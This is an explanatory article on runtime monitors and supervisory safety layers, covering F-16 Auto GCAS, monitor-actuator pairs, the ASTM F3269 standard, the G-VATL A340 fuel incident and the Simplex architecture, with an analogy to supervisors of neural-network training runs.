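# Runtime monitors and supervisory safety layers for automated control and model training

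## What is a supervisory safety layer, and where is one used?

A supervisory safety layer is a device or program that monitors an automated process while something else controls it. It intervenes, within limits its designers set in advance, when the controller is about to cause harm. Engineers add one when they cannot fully verify the controller, which may be a human pilot or an autopilot built around a neural network. Aircraft, nuclear reactors, chemical plants and cars have used such layers for decades. Engineers also use them when training neural networks, where a program may lower a setting or return the run to an earlier state while the staff are asleep.

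The idea has many names. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) call it run time assurance in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* and list uses in road vehicles, walking robots, air traffic control, spacecraft, robot arms and propulsion. Their opening example is a fighter aircraft.

### The Auto GCAS recovery of May 2016

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software designed to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it together, and the Air Force began fitting it to F-16 fighters in autumn 2014. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain.

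A student pilot was training in an F-16 over the Arizona desert on 5 May 2016 (the date given in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*) when he lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity) and more than 400 knots. Hobbs and colleagues report that the turn became a dive and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude, altitude" shortly before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet. At 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet, the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover. At about the time of the last call, the aircraft's software took over the flight controls, rolled the wings level and pulled up. Design World's *F-16 autopilot saves unconscious pilot from fatal nosedive* puts the takeover at about 8,700 feet. The aircraft came out of the dive less than 3,000 feet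 above the ground. The student helped slightly; according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, he regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder than the software was already pulling.

The F-16's collision-avoidance software needs few inputs. *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) lists the aircraft's position, its velocity and a digital map of the terrain, to which Lockheed Martin adds data on how the aircraft performs. The software uses these to project the flight path and compare it with the map. If the path meets the ground, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* in the Air Force's *Airman Magazine*, the software first warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, starts a 5-g climb, and returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. The pilot can override it. None of the inputs concerns the pilot, so the same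 software works whether the pilot has fainted, is disoriented or is staring at a target.

Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli division. He gave the figures on 2 December 2026 when announcing that Israel will fit the system to its own F-16s, as NEWSru.co.il reported in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

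Official counts of the aircraft saved by automatic ground collision avoidance differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. In April 2022 the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). Lockheed Martin accepted only one of the three F-22 saves, following guidance from a different Defense Department safety office.

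Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes the F-22 cases in detail. In one, over the Gulf of Mexico in December 2016, a disoriented pilot was descending at 9,400 feet a minute. An alert sounded at 1,540 feet, and the pilot pulled out at 1,430 without the software taking control. The Safety Center counted this as a save because the pilot would probably have hit the water, or at least gone below the permitted altitude, without the alert. Two competent offices can reasonably disagree about whether to count such a case, because the decision depends on a judgement about what would have happened.

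### The parts of a safety layer

The F-16 example illustrates most of the terms. The *controlled process* is the thing being controlled, here the aircraft. The *main controller*, here the pilot, is the complex, performance-seeking part that normally steers the process but isn't trusted to be safe on its own. The *monitor* measures the process or the main controller and computes whether a breach of some limit is close. In Auto GCAS, it projects the aircraft's path and compares it with the map. The *recovery function* is the simple, trusted action that takes over after the monitor triggers, here the roll and the 5-g pull. An *actuator* is the hardware that physically moves the process, such as the control surfaces on the wings and tail.

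The pilot and the recovery function use the same control surfaces, so the system also needs a switch between them. The monitor, recovery function and switch make up the *safety layer*.

Hobbs and colleagues put this in a compact form. The main controller sends a desired command $u_{\text{des}}$. The safety layer takes that command together with the current state of the process, $x$, and passes on an actual command $u_{\text{act}}$:

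$$(x,\ u_{\text{des}}) \mapsto u_{\text{act}}$$

The safety layer must keep the state within the limits and, as a second priority, keep $u_{\text{act}}$ as close to $u_{\text{des}}$ as those limits allow. For nearly all of a normal flight, the two commands are identical.

*Assured* generally means backed by enough evidence that people can rely on something at a stated level of rigour. Hobbs and colleagues use the word more strictly here, calling a layer assured when $u_{\text{act}}$ is always verifiably safe. The guarantee then holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller" (their term for the main controller). This is much of the layer's appeal, because engineers can verify a small layer once and then replace the complicated controller underneath it without repeating the work. Hobbs and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this guarantee. They intend the layer to add confidence,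 and they still want some independent reason to believe that the main controller is safe.

### Alarms, shutdowns, overrides and tuning

Safety layers differ in what their designers permit them to do, and this largely determines how much anyone can prove about them.

An alarm layer only warns, so a person has to act. It is the easiest layer to add to an existing system because it cannot itself push the process anywhere dangerous. Its value depends entirely on who hears the warning. An alarm was enough over the Gulf of Mexico, but over Arizona the warnings went to an unconscious man.

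A shutdown layer stops the process. In many reactors, the protection system drops control rods into the core to end the chain reaction, although pumps must still carry away the heat the fuel keeps producing. Shutdown requires a safe resting state. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a car, or an aircraft that can land vertically, can stop somewhere safe, but a conventional aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air. Its nearest equivalent is to keep flying in a safe circle.

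An override layer changes the command on its way to the actuator. It may replace the command, as Auto GCAS does after first acting as an alarm, or filter it, passing on the nearest version that keeps the process within its limits. For example, if a driver asks for more steering than the tyres can hold, a filter passes on only as much as they can hold. In both designs, every command goes through the layer before it takes effect, which provides a definite point at which to check it.

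A tuning layer leaves the main controller in charge and adjusts its settings. For example, if a heating controller starts to make the temperature swing between too hot and too cold, the layer could lower the controller's gain, which sets how strongly it reacts to an error.

Tuning is the hardest of these to assure because it has no end state that engineers can study in advance. A shutdown ends with the process at rest, and a fly-up ends with the aircraft climbing, wings level. After a change of gain, the untrusted controller keeps running with different settings, and the effect shows up later in behaviour that nobody had verified. If the effect is bad, the layer makes another change, starting from whatever state the last one produced. These repeated changes can themselves cause instability, because a system that is stable under each of two settings can become unstable when something switches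 between them at the wrong moments.

The guarantee that held for any main controller therefore no longer applies. To assure a tuning layer, designers have to show how this particular controller responds to every permitted setting in every state it might be in. They can narrow the problem with a *bounded intervention*, one whose size, range, frequency or total effect they limit in advance. A limit on the gain is easy to specify, but designers need a separate argument to show that it also limits the temperature of the room.

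### How a training run works

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers, its *weights*. A large language model has billions of them or more. Training is the search for good values, and it proceeds in steps. At each step the computers run the network on a batch of examples and calculate the *loss*, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicted the next piece of text. The computers then work out the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The *optimiser* is the algorithm that turns gradients into new weights. In its simplest form the rule is

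$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $w_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the *learning rate*, which sets how far the weights move.

A network with one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$ shows why the learning rate $\eta$ matters so much. The loss is smallest at $w = 0$ and its gradient is $2w$, so each step of gradient descent multiplies $w$ by $1 - 2\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight shrinks by a fifth at every step and approaches zero. With $\eta = 1.1$, it changes sign and grows in size by a fifth at every step, without limit. Real networks have no such simple formula, and the largest safe learning rate can shift during training. Widely used optimisers such as AdamW also keep running averages of past gradients, so each update depends on recent gradients as well as the current batch.

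Each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so the steps must run one after another. A run of 500,000 steps at ten seconds each takes 58 days, and larger runs take months. At more than 8,000 steps a day, nobody inspects each step, so engineers look at charts and set up alerts. They also have the run save a *checkpoint* at intervals, which is a copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages from which training can resume. Resuming from the latest checkpoint is a *restart*, and resuming from an earlier one is a *rollback*.

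A *training supervisor* is a program outside the optimiser that monitors the run and may change the run's settings or state. The control terms apply to it as follows.

| Control term | Auto GCAS | Training run | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled process | Aircraft | Weights and optimiser state as they change | Fair |
| Main controller | Pilot | Optimiser with its planned settings | Loose |
| Monitor | Path projection and terrain map | Program that reads the loss, gradients and similar signals | Fair |
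| Limit | The ground | Threshold on one of those signals | Loose |
| Actuator | Control surfaces | Code that writes the new weights | Fair |
| Recovery function | Roll and 5-g pull | Lower learning rate, rejected update or rollback | Loose |
| Safety layer | Auto GCAS as a whole | Training supervisor | Depends on what it may do |

The optimiser is an imperfect match for the main controller in two ways. First, it is much simpler than a pilot, only a few lines of arithmetic, although nobody can verify how that arithmetic will behave on a particular network with particular data. Second, the optimiser's running averages are part of the state that the supervisor is meant to protect, so the controller and the process overlap, unlike a pilot and an aircraft.

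The limits are also less certain in model training. A map gives a mountain's position to within an error that surveyors can estimate, but a threshold on the loss is an engineer's guess about which readings precede a ruined run, and a model can learn something undesirable while its loss falls smoothly. This uncertainty also makes it hard to define the safe set, the states from which the recovery function can still keep the system within every limit.

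Training has recovery options that an aircraft lacks. Pausing a run preserves its state but leaves hardware idle. A rollback undoes damage, but it returns the run to a state that has already led to trouble once, and the same data and settings may lead there again. Lowering the learning rate is a form of tuning and has all the same difficulties. Engineers trust the 5-g pull because of test evidence. Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic fly-ups over 103 test flights without a failure. Similar evidence would be needed to call a cut in the learning rate a recovery function in the full sense.

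### Faults, failures and wrong interventions

A *fault* is a defect or abnormal condition in a component, such as a stuck sensor or a wrong line of code. A *failure* is the event in which a component or system stops doing what it should. A fault can lie dormant for years before it causes a failure, and some faults never cause one.

A safety layer can itself fail in two ways. In a *missed failure*, the main controller breaks a safety limit and the monitor does not act. For example, an aircraft hits the ground, or a training run fails overnight. In a *false intervention*, the safety layer acts when it should not have. It might pull the aircraft up in the middle of a low-level attack, or discard a day of training because of a disturbance that would have passed on its own. Some reliability engineers call these Type 1 and Type 2 failures. Statisticians use the reverse numbering and call a false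 alarm a Type 1 error, which often causes confusion.

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer dangers but interrupts more often. According to Shapiro, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions, the system's purpose, below doing no harm and not interfering, in that order. A needless 5-g pull in close formation could itself kill someone, and pilots who had experienced a few would presumably use the override.

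To tell a false intervention from a justified one, engineers need to know what would have happened without it. The same difficulty divided the two safety offices over the F-22s. The answer is easier to find for a training run, because engineers can rerun the training from the checkpoint with the supervisor switched off, if they are willing to pay for the computing time.

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the process industries have worked out what requirements a safety layer must meet before anyone relies on it, and what evidence is needed for each. How many of those requirements can a training supervisor meet, given that its main controller, limits and recovery function fit the pattern only loosely?

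## How is monitoring kept apart from actuation?

A monitor is useful only if it still works after the main controller has gone wrong. Auto GCAS met this condition with almost no extra design work, because whatever makes a pilot faint has no effect on the software. When the main controller is a computer, it may share a chip, a sensor, a power supply or a mistaken requirement with its monitor. One fault in the shared part can then disable both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. Engineers also want *freedom from interference*, meaning that a fault in one component cannot make another violate its safety requirement. For example, a faulty program must not be able to overwrite its monitor's memory.

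### The monitor-actuator pair

A long-established way to separate monitoring from actuation is the *monitor-actuator pair*, which Douglass (2002) described in the textbook *Real-Time Design Patterns*. The name is confusing because the "actuator" is the main controller, the computer that calculates the commands, and not the hardware that moves the process.

*Monitor Actuator Pair Design Pattern* (Koopman, 2014) explains the arrangement with an electronic throttle. One chip reads the accelerator pedal and calculates how far to open the throttle. A second chip reads the inputs and the first chip's output, and runs simple checks, such as whether the first chip is still producing results at regular intervals and whether the throttle angle is reasonable given the position of the brake pedal. If a check fails, the second chip resets the first and may move the throttle to a safe position. The second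 chip can be much simpler than the first because it only has to detect a dangerous throttle angle, not calculate the right one.

Koopman insists that a monitor run on a different chip from the main controller, because car makers sell so many vehicles that some chip, or the software on it, will eventually fail in an arbitrarily unsafe way. The inputs need to be separate for the same reason. Fitting two pedal sensors doesn't help if both signals pass through one analogue-to-digital converter, the circuit that turns a voltage into a number, because a fault there can falsify both readings in a way that still makes them agree. He cites Mauser's 1999 study of a throttle that could run away unless it had two processors and two converters. Each chip must also compare the two readings itself, because if only one does, a fault in that chip can corrupt a reading and still report a match.

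The monitor must also be able to act without the main chip's cooperation. Koopman prefers something like a hardware reset line, which the main chip cannot block whatever its software does. He calls it bad practice for the monitor to send a reset request to a small task on the main chip, which then restarts the program, because the monitor then relies on the faulty chip to repair itself. DO-178B, the 1992 standard for aircraft software, similarly allows designers to count on a monitor only if the failure that causes the hazard leaves the monitor and its protective mechanism working.

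Douglass, in *Realtime Design Patterns*, uses *channel* to mean the whole path from acquiring the data to moving the hardware. The separation has to hold along all of that path, so two chips that share a converter at one end or a reset task at the other are not independent channels.

### Lanes in aircraft computers, trips in process plants

Airliners put the controller and its monitor in the same box. An Airbus A340-600 has two fuel computers, each containing a command processor and a monitor processor, called *lanes*. In *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL*, Barnett (2007) explains that the command lane controls the pumps and valves. The monitor lane repeats the calculation, compares the answers, and can cut the command lane off from the output board. In a guest lecture at Berkeley, Rushby (2009) outlined a related design called the self-checking pair, in which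 two computers compare results and shut down if they disagree, leaving the work to another pair.

A lane that repeats the other lane's calculation is good at catching a hardware fault there, but it can't catch a mistaken requirement, because both lanes will calculate the same wrong answer. The A340's fuel computers therefore have some extra protection from a third processor, the integrity checker, which calculates the fuel quantity with a different algorithm. Even when the comparison between lanes detects a fault, disconnecting the outputs only stops the wrong command, and another computer or the crew must then run the pumps.

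Process plants separate the two functions on a larger scale. The control system of a chemical plant adjusts valves to keep a vessel at its target pressure. The trip system shuts the plant down if the pressure passes a limit, ideally through its own sensor, logic and valve. Walsch (2015), in lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich, distinguishes protection systems, which act on demand less than once a year, from control systems, which act continuously. For many protection systems, the safe state is with the power off, so engineers can use a shut-off valve that an electric current holds open and a spring closes. A power cut or a broken wire then also shuts the plant down.

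A system that acts so rarely can have a fault for months without anyone noticing. Daily operation doesn't reveal the fault, so the operators have to test for it.

Koopman gives the example of a water heater's relief valve, which opens if steam forms in the tank. A failure in the thermostat's electronics cannot hold the valve shut.

### A reference architecture for aircraft

The standards body ASTM International describes a complete safety layer for aircraft in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21. The standard is meant mainly for drones with software that nobody can certify by the usual route. It replaced a first edition from 2017, and ASTM lists it as active.

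ASTM calls the main controller the *complex function*. It can be any function that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance, perhaps because it uses machine learning or because it came from a car-parts supplier who won't release the source code. It can also be a person. In the standard's ground-collision example, the complex function is the pilot, since a licence doesn't cover every way a person can fail. The complex function is surrounded by an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, all of which must be assured.

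The *input manager* receives the incoming data, some of it unassured, and passes only validated data to the monitor and the recovery function. It first checks the form of each value. For example, a compass heading must lie between 0 and 360 degrees, so the input manager marks any other value as invalid. It then compares independent measurements, using a model of how they should behave together. If the altimeter shows a steady descent while the vertical-speed sensor shows a climb, at least one of them is wrong, even though each value is plausible by itself. ASTM requires this consistency check even for data that is already assured.

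Validation protects the monitor from false inputs, such as a wrong altitude, which would make even a flawless monitor produce a wrong result, and from malformed values, which could crash it. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues (2021), in *ASTM F3269*, describe a draft of the second edition in which the complex function's output went straight to both the monitor and the switch. They report that their working group was still debating whether to send either signal through the input manager first. In the published edition, the monitor's copy goes through the input manager and the switch's copy does not. ASTM adds that the checks must preserve the behaviour of the signal. If the input manager reduced an extreme command to a normal size, the monitor could not detect the problem.

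The *safety monitor* compares the behaviour of the aircraft, the complex function or both with a threshold. Designers set this threshold inside the real limit to leave time for recovery. The monitor must select exactly one source for the output at every moment. The *switch* accepts that selection only from the monitor, so the complex function cannot keep itself in control by sending the switch a message. The *recovery function* uses only assured data and must have an output ready when selected. The evidence that each part needs depends on how serious a failure of the complex function would be.

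F3269 recommends partitioning but doesn't require it, and designers may spread the parts across hardware and software as they wish. A team could run all five parts on one processor without breaking any explicit rule in the standard, though Koopman would reject that design. ASTM expects designers to handle hardware and software integration separately.

ASTM does require designers to work out where the safety layer is effective. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the set of operating points at which monitor $j$ can detect misbehaviour, and $D_{RF_i}$ the set at which recovery function $i$ can keep the aircraft safe, in both cases with assurance. The coverage is then

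$$D_{\text{RTA}} = \Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big) \cap \Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big)$$

An operating point is covered if at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work there. Suppose a drone's only recovery function is a parachute that needs 50 metres to open, and its only monitor depends on satellite positioning. Coverage then excludes all flight below 50 metres, and flight at any height in a canyon with no reception. ASTM does not allow operation outside the coverage, so the designers must add another monitor or recovery function, or keep the drone out of those places.

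The formula matches monitors to recovery functions by location and ignores the kind of fault. On its own, it would count a point as covered even if the only monitor there detected engine trouble and the only recovery function steered away from hills. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition more carefully, requiring that at each point some monitor can detect the misbehaviour and trigger a *suitable* recovery function. ASTM has a separate requirement to the same effect.

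An aircraft may carry several safety layers as long as no two output the same data. Two layers that both command the elevator could cancel each other out. Designers who want several monitors over one output must put them in a single layer with an *arbitrator*. If a terrain monitor recommends a climb while a traffic monitor recommends a descent, the arbitrator must choose one recovery function. ASTM requires a priority scheme but doesn't specify which, though it suggests choosing the lowest-risk option as one possibility. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more detailed research on arbitration. A training run could have the same problem if one program lowered the learning rate whenever the loss jumped and another raised it whenever progress slowed.

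### What each kind of separation stops

Designers can choose from several measures, each of which guards against particular faults. Teaching slides from Brown University list the resources through which a non-critical task can disturb a critical one, including memory, processor time, power, sensors and communication. Rushby would put redundant computers in physically separate units, each with its own power and cooling. *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, recommends that the monitor also have its own specification, programming language and development tools.

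| What the monitor has to itself | Fault that this stops | What can still disable both |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor and input circuit | A false reading misleads both | Conditions that affect both sensors, such as ice |
| Processor | A crash or chip fault halts both | The same bug in both programs |
| Power supply and cooling | A power cut or overheating stops both | A fire that reaches both units |
| Memory partition | The main controller overwrites the monitor's data | A fault in the chip they share |
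| Time partition | The main controller uses up the monitor's processor time | A fault in the clock they share |
| Development team | One person's slip ends up in both programs | Inputs that are hard for any team to handle |
| Specification | Both programs carry out the same wrong requirement | A hazard that nobody foresaw |

A monitor and the main controller can interfere with each other, particularly in their timing. Many monitoring tools insert their checks into the program they monitor. Pike, Wegmann and colleagues (2012), in *Copilot*, reject this for aircraft because the extra instructions change the program's timing, perhaps unpredictably. Copilot, their language for generating monitors, instead produces a separate process that samples the program's variables at fixed times. This process can run in its own time slots or on another processor.

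Sampling can cause false alarms. For example, if a variable repeats the pattern 0, 1, 1 and the monitor misses the second 0, it will read 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and report a fault that never happened. Pike and colleagues prevent these false alarms by giving the program and its monitor a common clock and a fixed schedule. This makes the monitor slightly less separate from the program, since a fault in the clock now affects both.

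Separate teams help less than one might expect. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, review experiments in which programmers independently wrote several versions of the same software, and the versions did not fail independently. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. Separate teams still provide a benefit, but its size can't be calculated by assuming that the failures are unrelated.

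### Sizewell B

The designers of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, separated two protection systems by building them with different technologies. According to Littlewood and Rushby, the primary system is software, with about 100,000 lines of code. It does much more than shut down the reactor, including extensive testing of its own hardware. The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less, and works without software. Either system can shut down the reactor on its own.

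The primary and secondary systems both respond to the reactor, and neither supervises the other the way a monitor lane supervises a command lane. A bug in the primary software therefore cannot stop the secondary system, and the two cannot share a programming error because only the primary system has a program. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that 100,000 lines of code were free of mistakes, so the primary system was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary system is simple enough that its engineers might credibly claim it has no design faults.

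Because either channel can trip the reactor alone, a false trip in either one stops the plant. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a reactor, since a shutdown costs money but is usually safe. Both channels could still fail if the people who specified them made the same mistake about which conditions are dangerous.

Littlewood and Rushby also want as little coordination as possible between the two channels, because any logic that coordinates them is a shared component. An example is a rule that uses one channel only when the other has failed. Airbus had built a rule of this kind into the A340's fuel warnings.

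### The A340 that ran short of fuel with tonnes on board

On 8 February 2005 an A340-600 (registration G-VATL) was flying from Hong Kong to London. About 11 hours after take-off, over the Netherlands, its number 1 engine lost power because the tank feeding it was empty. A few minutes later the number 4 engine began to fail for the same reason. The aircraft still had nearly 27 tonnes of fuel on board, most of it in other tanks, according to Barnett, who led the inquiry for the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB). The crew opened the valves that connect the tanks, which saved the number 4 engine, and landed at Amsterdam on three engines.

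The master fuel computer, one of two, should have been moving fuel into the tanks that feed the engines. AAIB's *Report on the Incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2007), a summary of the inquiry, records that the transfers stopped almost eight hours before the engine stopped. The master's outputs to the pumps and valves had failed, and the data buses that should have carried its warnings to the cockpit had failed too.

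The other fuel computer should then have taken over. Each computer rated its own health from 0 (best) to 7 (worst), and the one with the better rating became master. In the table Barnett reproduces, a computer with a failed output interface is rated 4, and one whose command and monitor lanes have disagreed is rated 5. Such disagreements were common on this aircraft type because the lanes ran on unsynchronised clocks, a problem much like the one Pike and colleagues describe. On the software version in use, a faulty temperature sensor could also lower a computer's rating to 5, and G-VATL had long had such a fault. A computer that could not command any pumps could therefore outrank one with a spurious sensor fault. The AAIB concluded that the second computer probably had the worse rating, because of earlier faults, and so could not take control.

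A separate unit, the fuel data concentrator, produced a backup low-fuel signal for each engine's tank. For the tanks of engines 1 and 4, it triggered at somewhere between 704 and 840 kg, below the 1,000 kg at which the fuel computers gave their warning. But the flight warning computer used the backup signal only if both fuel computers had failed. The second was partly working and still sending fuel quantities, so the crew received no warning. This breaks Koopman's rule that a monitor must be able to act whatever the main controller does or fails to do.

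As a further safeguard, the integrity checker inside each fuel computer should have disconnected that computer's outputs and handed control to the other computer if a low-fuel warning was due and did not appear. Barnett found that an oversight in the installed software prevented this.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers had the backup warning trigger only after both computers failed because they wanted to avoid false warnings. A healthy fuel computer had more sensor data and could estimate the fuel more accurately. If so, a sensible attempt to reduce false interventions made the monitor dependent on what it monitored. Separate hardware could not have helped, because the flaw was in the specification. The rules for choosing a master and the rules for issuing a warning relied on the same wrong idea of a healthy fuel computer.

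The AAIB recommended that Airbus let the backup signal trigger a warning whatever the state of the other computers, and that a computer with failed outputs never be master. It also asked European and American regulators to require an independent low-fuel warning on large airliners. Europe already required one on small aeroplanes and helicopters.

Littlewood and Rushby propose monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, rather than the level in an engine's tank. A low level appears when little time is left, but the distribution would have shown a problem much earlier in the flight. Monitoring it also seems unlikely to cause false alarms, so the designers would have had less reason to make the warning depend on the fuel computers.

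## How does a safety layer decide when and how far to intervene?

The A340's low-fuel warnings triggered at fixed levels. A fixed level works only if there is still time to recover once the process reaches it, and in many processes no single level guarantees that. A car 30 metres from a wall is in no danger at walking pace, but at motorway speed it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. Designers therefore have to base the trigger on which combinations of distance and speed still allow a recovery.

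### Allowed states and safe states

The *state* of a process, $x$, is the set of numbers needed to predict what it will do next. For the car, these are its distance from the wall, $d$, and its speed, $v$. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The *allowed set* contains every state that breaks no limit now (for the car, every state with $d > 0$). The *safe set* contains the states from which the recovery function can keep the process within every limit from now on.

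If the brakes slow the car by $b$ metres per second every second, it needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. The safe set is then every state in which the margin $h$ is not negative:

$$h(x) = d - \frac{v^2}{2b} \ge 0$$

At 20 m/s, with $b = 5$ m/s², the car needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from the wall at that speed, it is still in the allowed set because it hasn't touched anything, but it will hit the wall at 10 m/s even with full braking.

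The safe set depends on both the process and the recovery function, so better brakes would enlarge it. Hobbs and colleagues call the largest safe set that any permitted commands could achieve the *viability kernel*. A layer with one simple recovery function usually protects a smaller set, so it sometimes intervenes earlier than it would need to if it could use a better manoeuvre.

A safe set must be *forward invariant*, meaning a process that starts inside it never leaves while the recovery function is in control. The car's safe set meets this condition because, under full braking, the remaining distance and the distance needed to stop shrink at the same rate, so $h$ stays constant until the car stops.

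For an aircraft with dozens of state variables, engineers often can't write down a formula for $h$. The monitor can instead simulate the recovery manoeuvre from the current state, as Auto GCAS does, and check that the path breaks no limit and ends in a state known to be safe indefinitely, such as at rest or flying in a safe circle. A few seconds of simulation can then establish safety for all later time. Hobbs and colleagues note that the prediction becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs, and that the computer checks only a finite number of points along the path, so the path could break a limit between two of them.

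### Where the trigger has to be

A monitor that triggered at exactly 40 metres would be too late, because measuring, calculating and applying the brakes all take time. Suppose the whole sequence takes up to $\tau$ seconds, and the main controller may accelerate at up to $a$ in the meantime. The trigger distance must cover the distance travelled during the delay plus the braking distance from the higher speed:

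$$D = v\tau + \tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2 + \frac{(v + a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

With a delay of 0.5 s and an acceleration of 3 m/s², the car travels 10.4 metres before the brakes act and is then moving at 21.5 m/s. It needs another 46.2 metres to stop, so the trigger must be set at about 56.6 metres. If the car held a steady 20 m/s during the delay, 50 metres would be enough. The other 6.6 metres come from assuming that the main controller does the worst thing it can until it is overridden.

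This assumption makes the guarantee independent of the main controller, but it causes early interventions. If a careful driver plans to brake at 50 metres, the safety layer still takes over at 56.6. How early is too early depends on the people involved. According to Hobbs and colleagues, test pilots for Auto GCAS dived at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and the designers then accepted recoveries that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

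### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the *Simplex architecture*, the best-known design for switching between a complex controller and a simple one. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a sorting problem. Bubble Sort is slow but simple enough to verify, while a faster program is too complicated to verify. A small verified routine lets the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

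Control is harder than sorting because there is often no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to check only whether the simple controller could still handle the resulting state. If it might not, the layer rejects the command. Otherwise, the layer allows it. He cites the Boeing 777, whose normal flight-control software is new and elaborate, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can handle.

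Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more generally as a way of combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. The simple controller provides the safety and doesn't have to perform the task well. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating *capability* from *authority*. A learned controller supplies the performance, but its commands reach the process only if the runtime check permits them.

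In the version that Hobbs and colleagues set out, the layer repeats four steps:

1. It measures the current state $x$.
2. It receives the main controller's command, $u_{\text{des}}$.
3. It uses a model of the process, $F$, to predict the next state, $F(x, u_{\text{des}})$.
4. If the predicted state is in the safe set, it passes the command on. If not, it applies the recovery function's command, $u_b$, instead.

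The proof that this works is by induction. Suppose the process is in the safe set now. The layer passes the main controller's command only after checking that it keeps the next state in the safe set. Otherwise the layer applies the recovery command, which also keeps the next state in the set because the set is invariant under the recovery function. The same argument applies at every later step, so a process that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

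The proof assumes nothing about the main controller, but it makes three assumptions about the rest of the system. The model must be correct, including about how well the recovery function works. The state measurements must be trustworthy. The layer must act within a known worst-case delay, which the model or the safe set must include. Every guarantee in this section depends on these assumptions, even if it relaxes others.

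The car shows what happens when one fails. Suppose the trigger is at 56.6 metres and the main controller accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes act:

| Premise that fails | What is actually true | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The brakes manage 4 m/s², not 5 | 9.6 m/s |
| Delay | The layer takes 0.7 s, not 0.5 | 8.4 m/s |
| Measurement | The wall is 5 m closer than the sensor reading | 7.1 m/s |

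If engineers can bound such errors, they can allow for them by checking every state the process might reach under the worst sensor error and the worst disturbance, rather than a single predicted state. The layer intervenes unless all of those states are safe, so it acts further from the unsafe region. This method no longer assumes that the model is exact, but it does assume that the bounds are right.

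The delay matters especially when the main controller is a neural network, because the software and graphics chips that run such networks are built for average speed, and their response times vary. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put a neural controller and its safety layer on one chip, in two compartments that a small supervisory program kept apart. The layer could switch to a backup controller if the network's output was late. They tried the design on a physical rover and on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm keeps balanced upright. For the pendulum, they calculated a region from which the backup controller always brings the rod back to balance, and used it to set the switching boundary. They warn that designers must measure the delay across both compartments precisely, because the delay itself can make the system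 unstable.

### Giving control back

Early versions of Simplex left the recovery function in control until a person re-enabled the main controller. This is safe but often impractical, since a rover that stops in front of a rock can't continue its route until someone intervenes. If the layer instead returns control as soon as the danger passes, the main controller may drive the system straight back to the safety boundary, and the two controllers can alternate many times a second. This switching wears out the actuators, even though the process stays within its formal safety limits.

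The usual remedy is hysteresis, a stricter condition for returning control than for taking it. In *Neural Simplex Architecture*, Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) use it in a simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s. At that speed, their safety layer takes over when the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 metres. It returns control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away, so the rover can take several more steps at any speed before the layer could take over again. For other processes, they simulate the main controller a short time ahead and return control only if the layer would not have to take over during that period.

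The condition for returning control affects performance more than safety. If the layer returns control too early, it has to switch again, but the safety proof still holds as long as the layer keeps checking every command.

### Changing a command as little as possible

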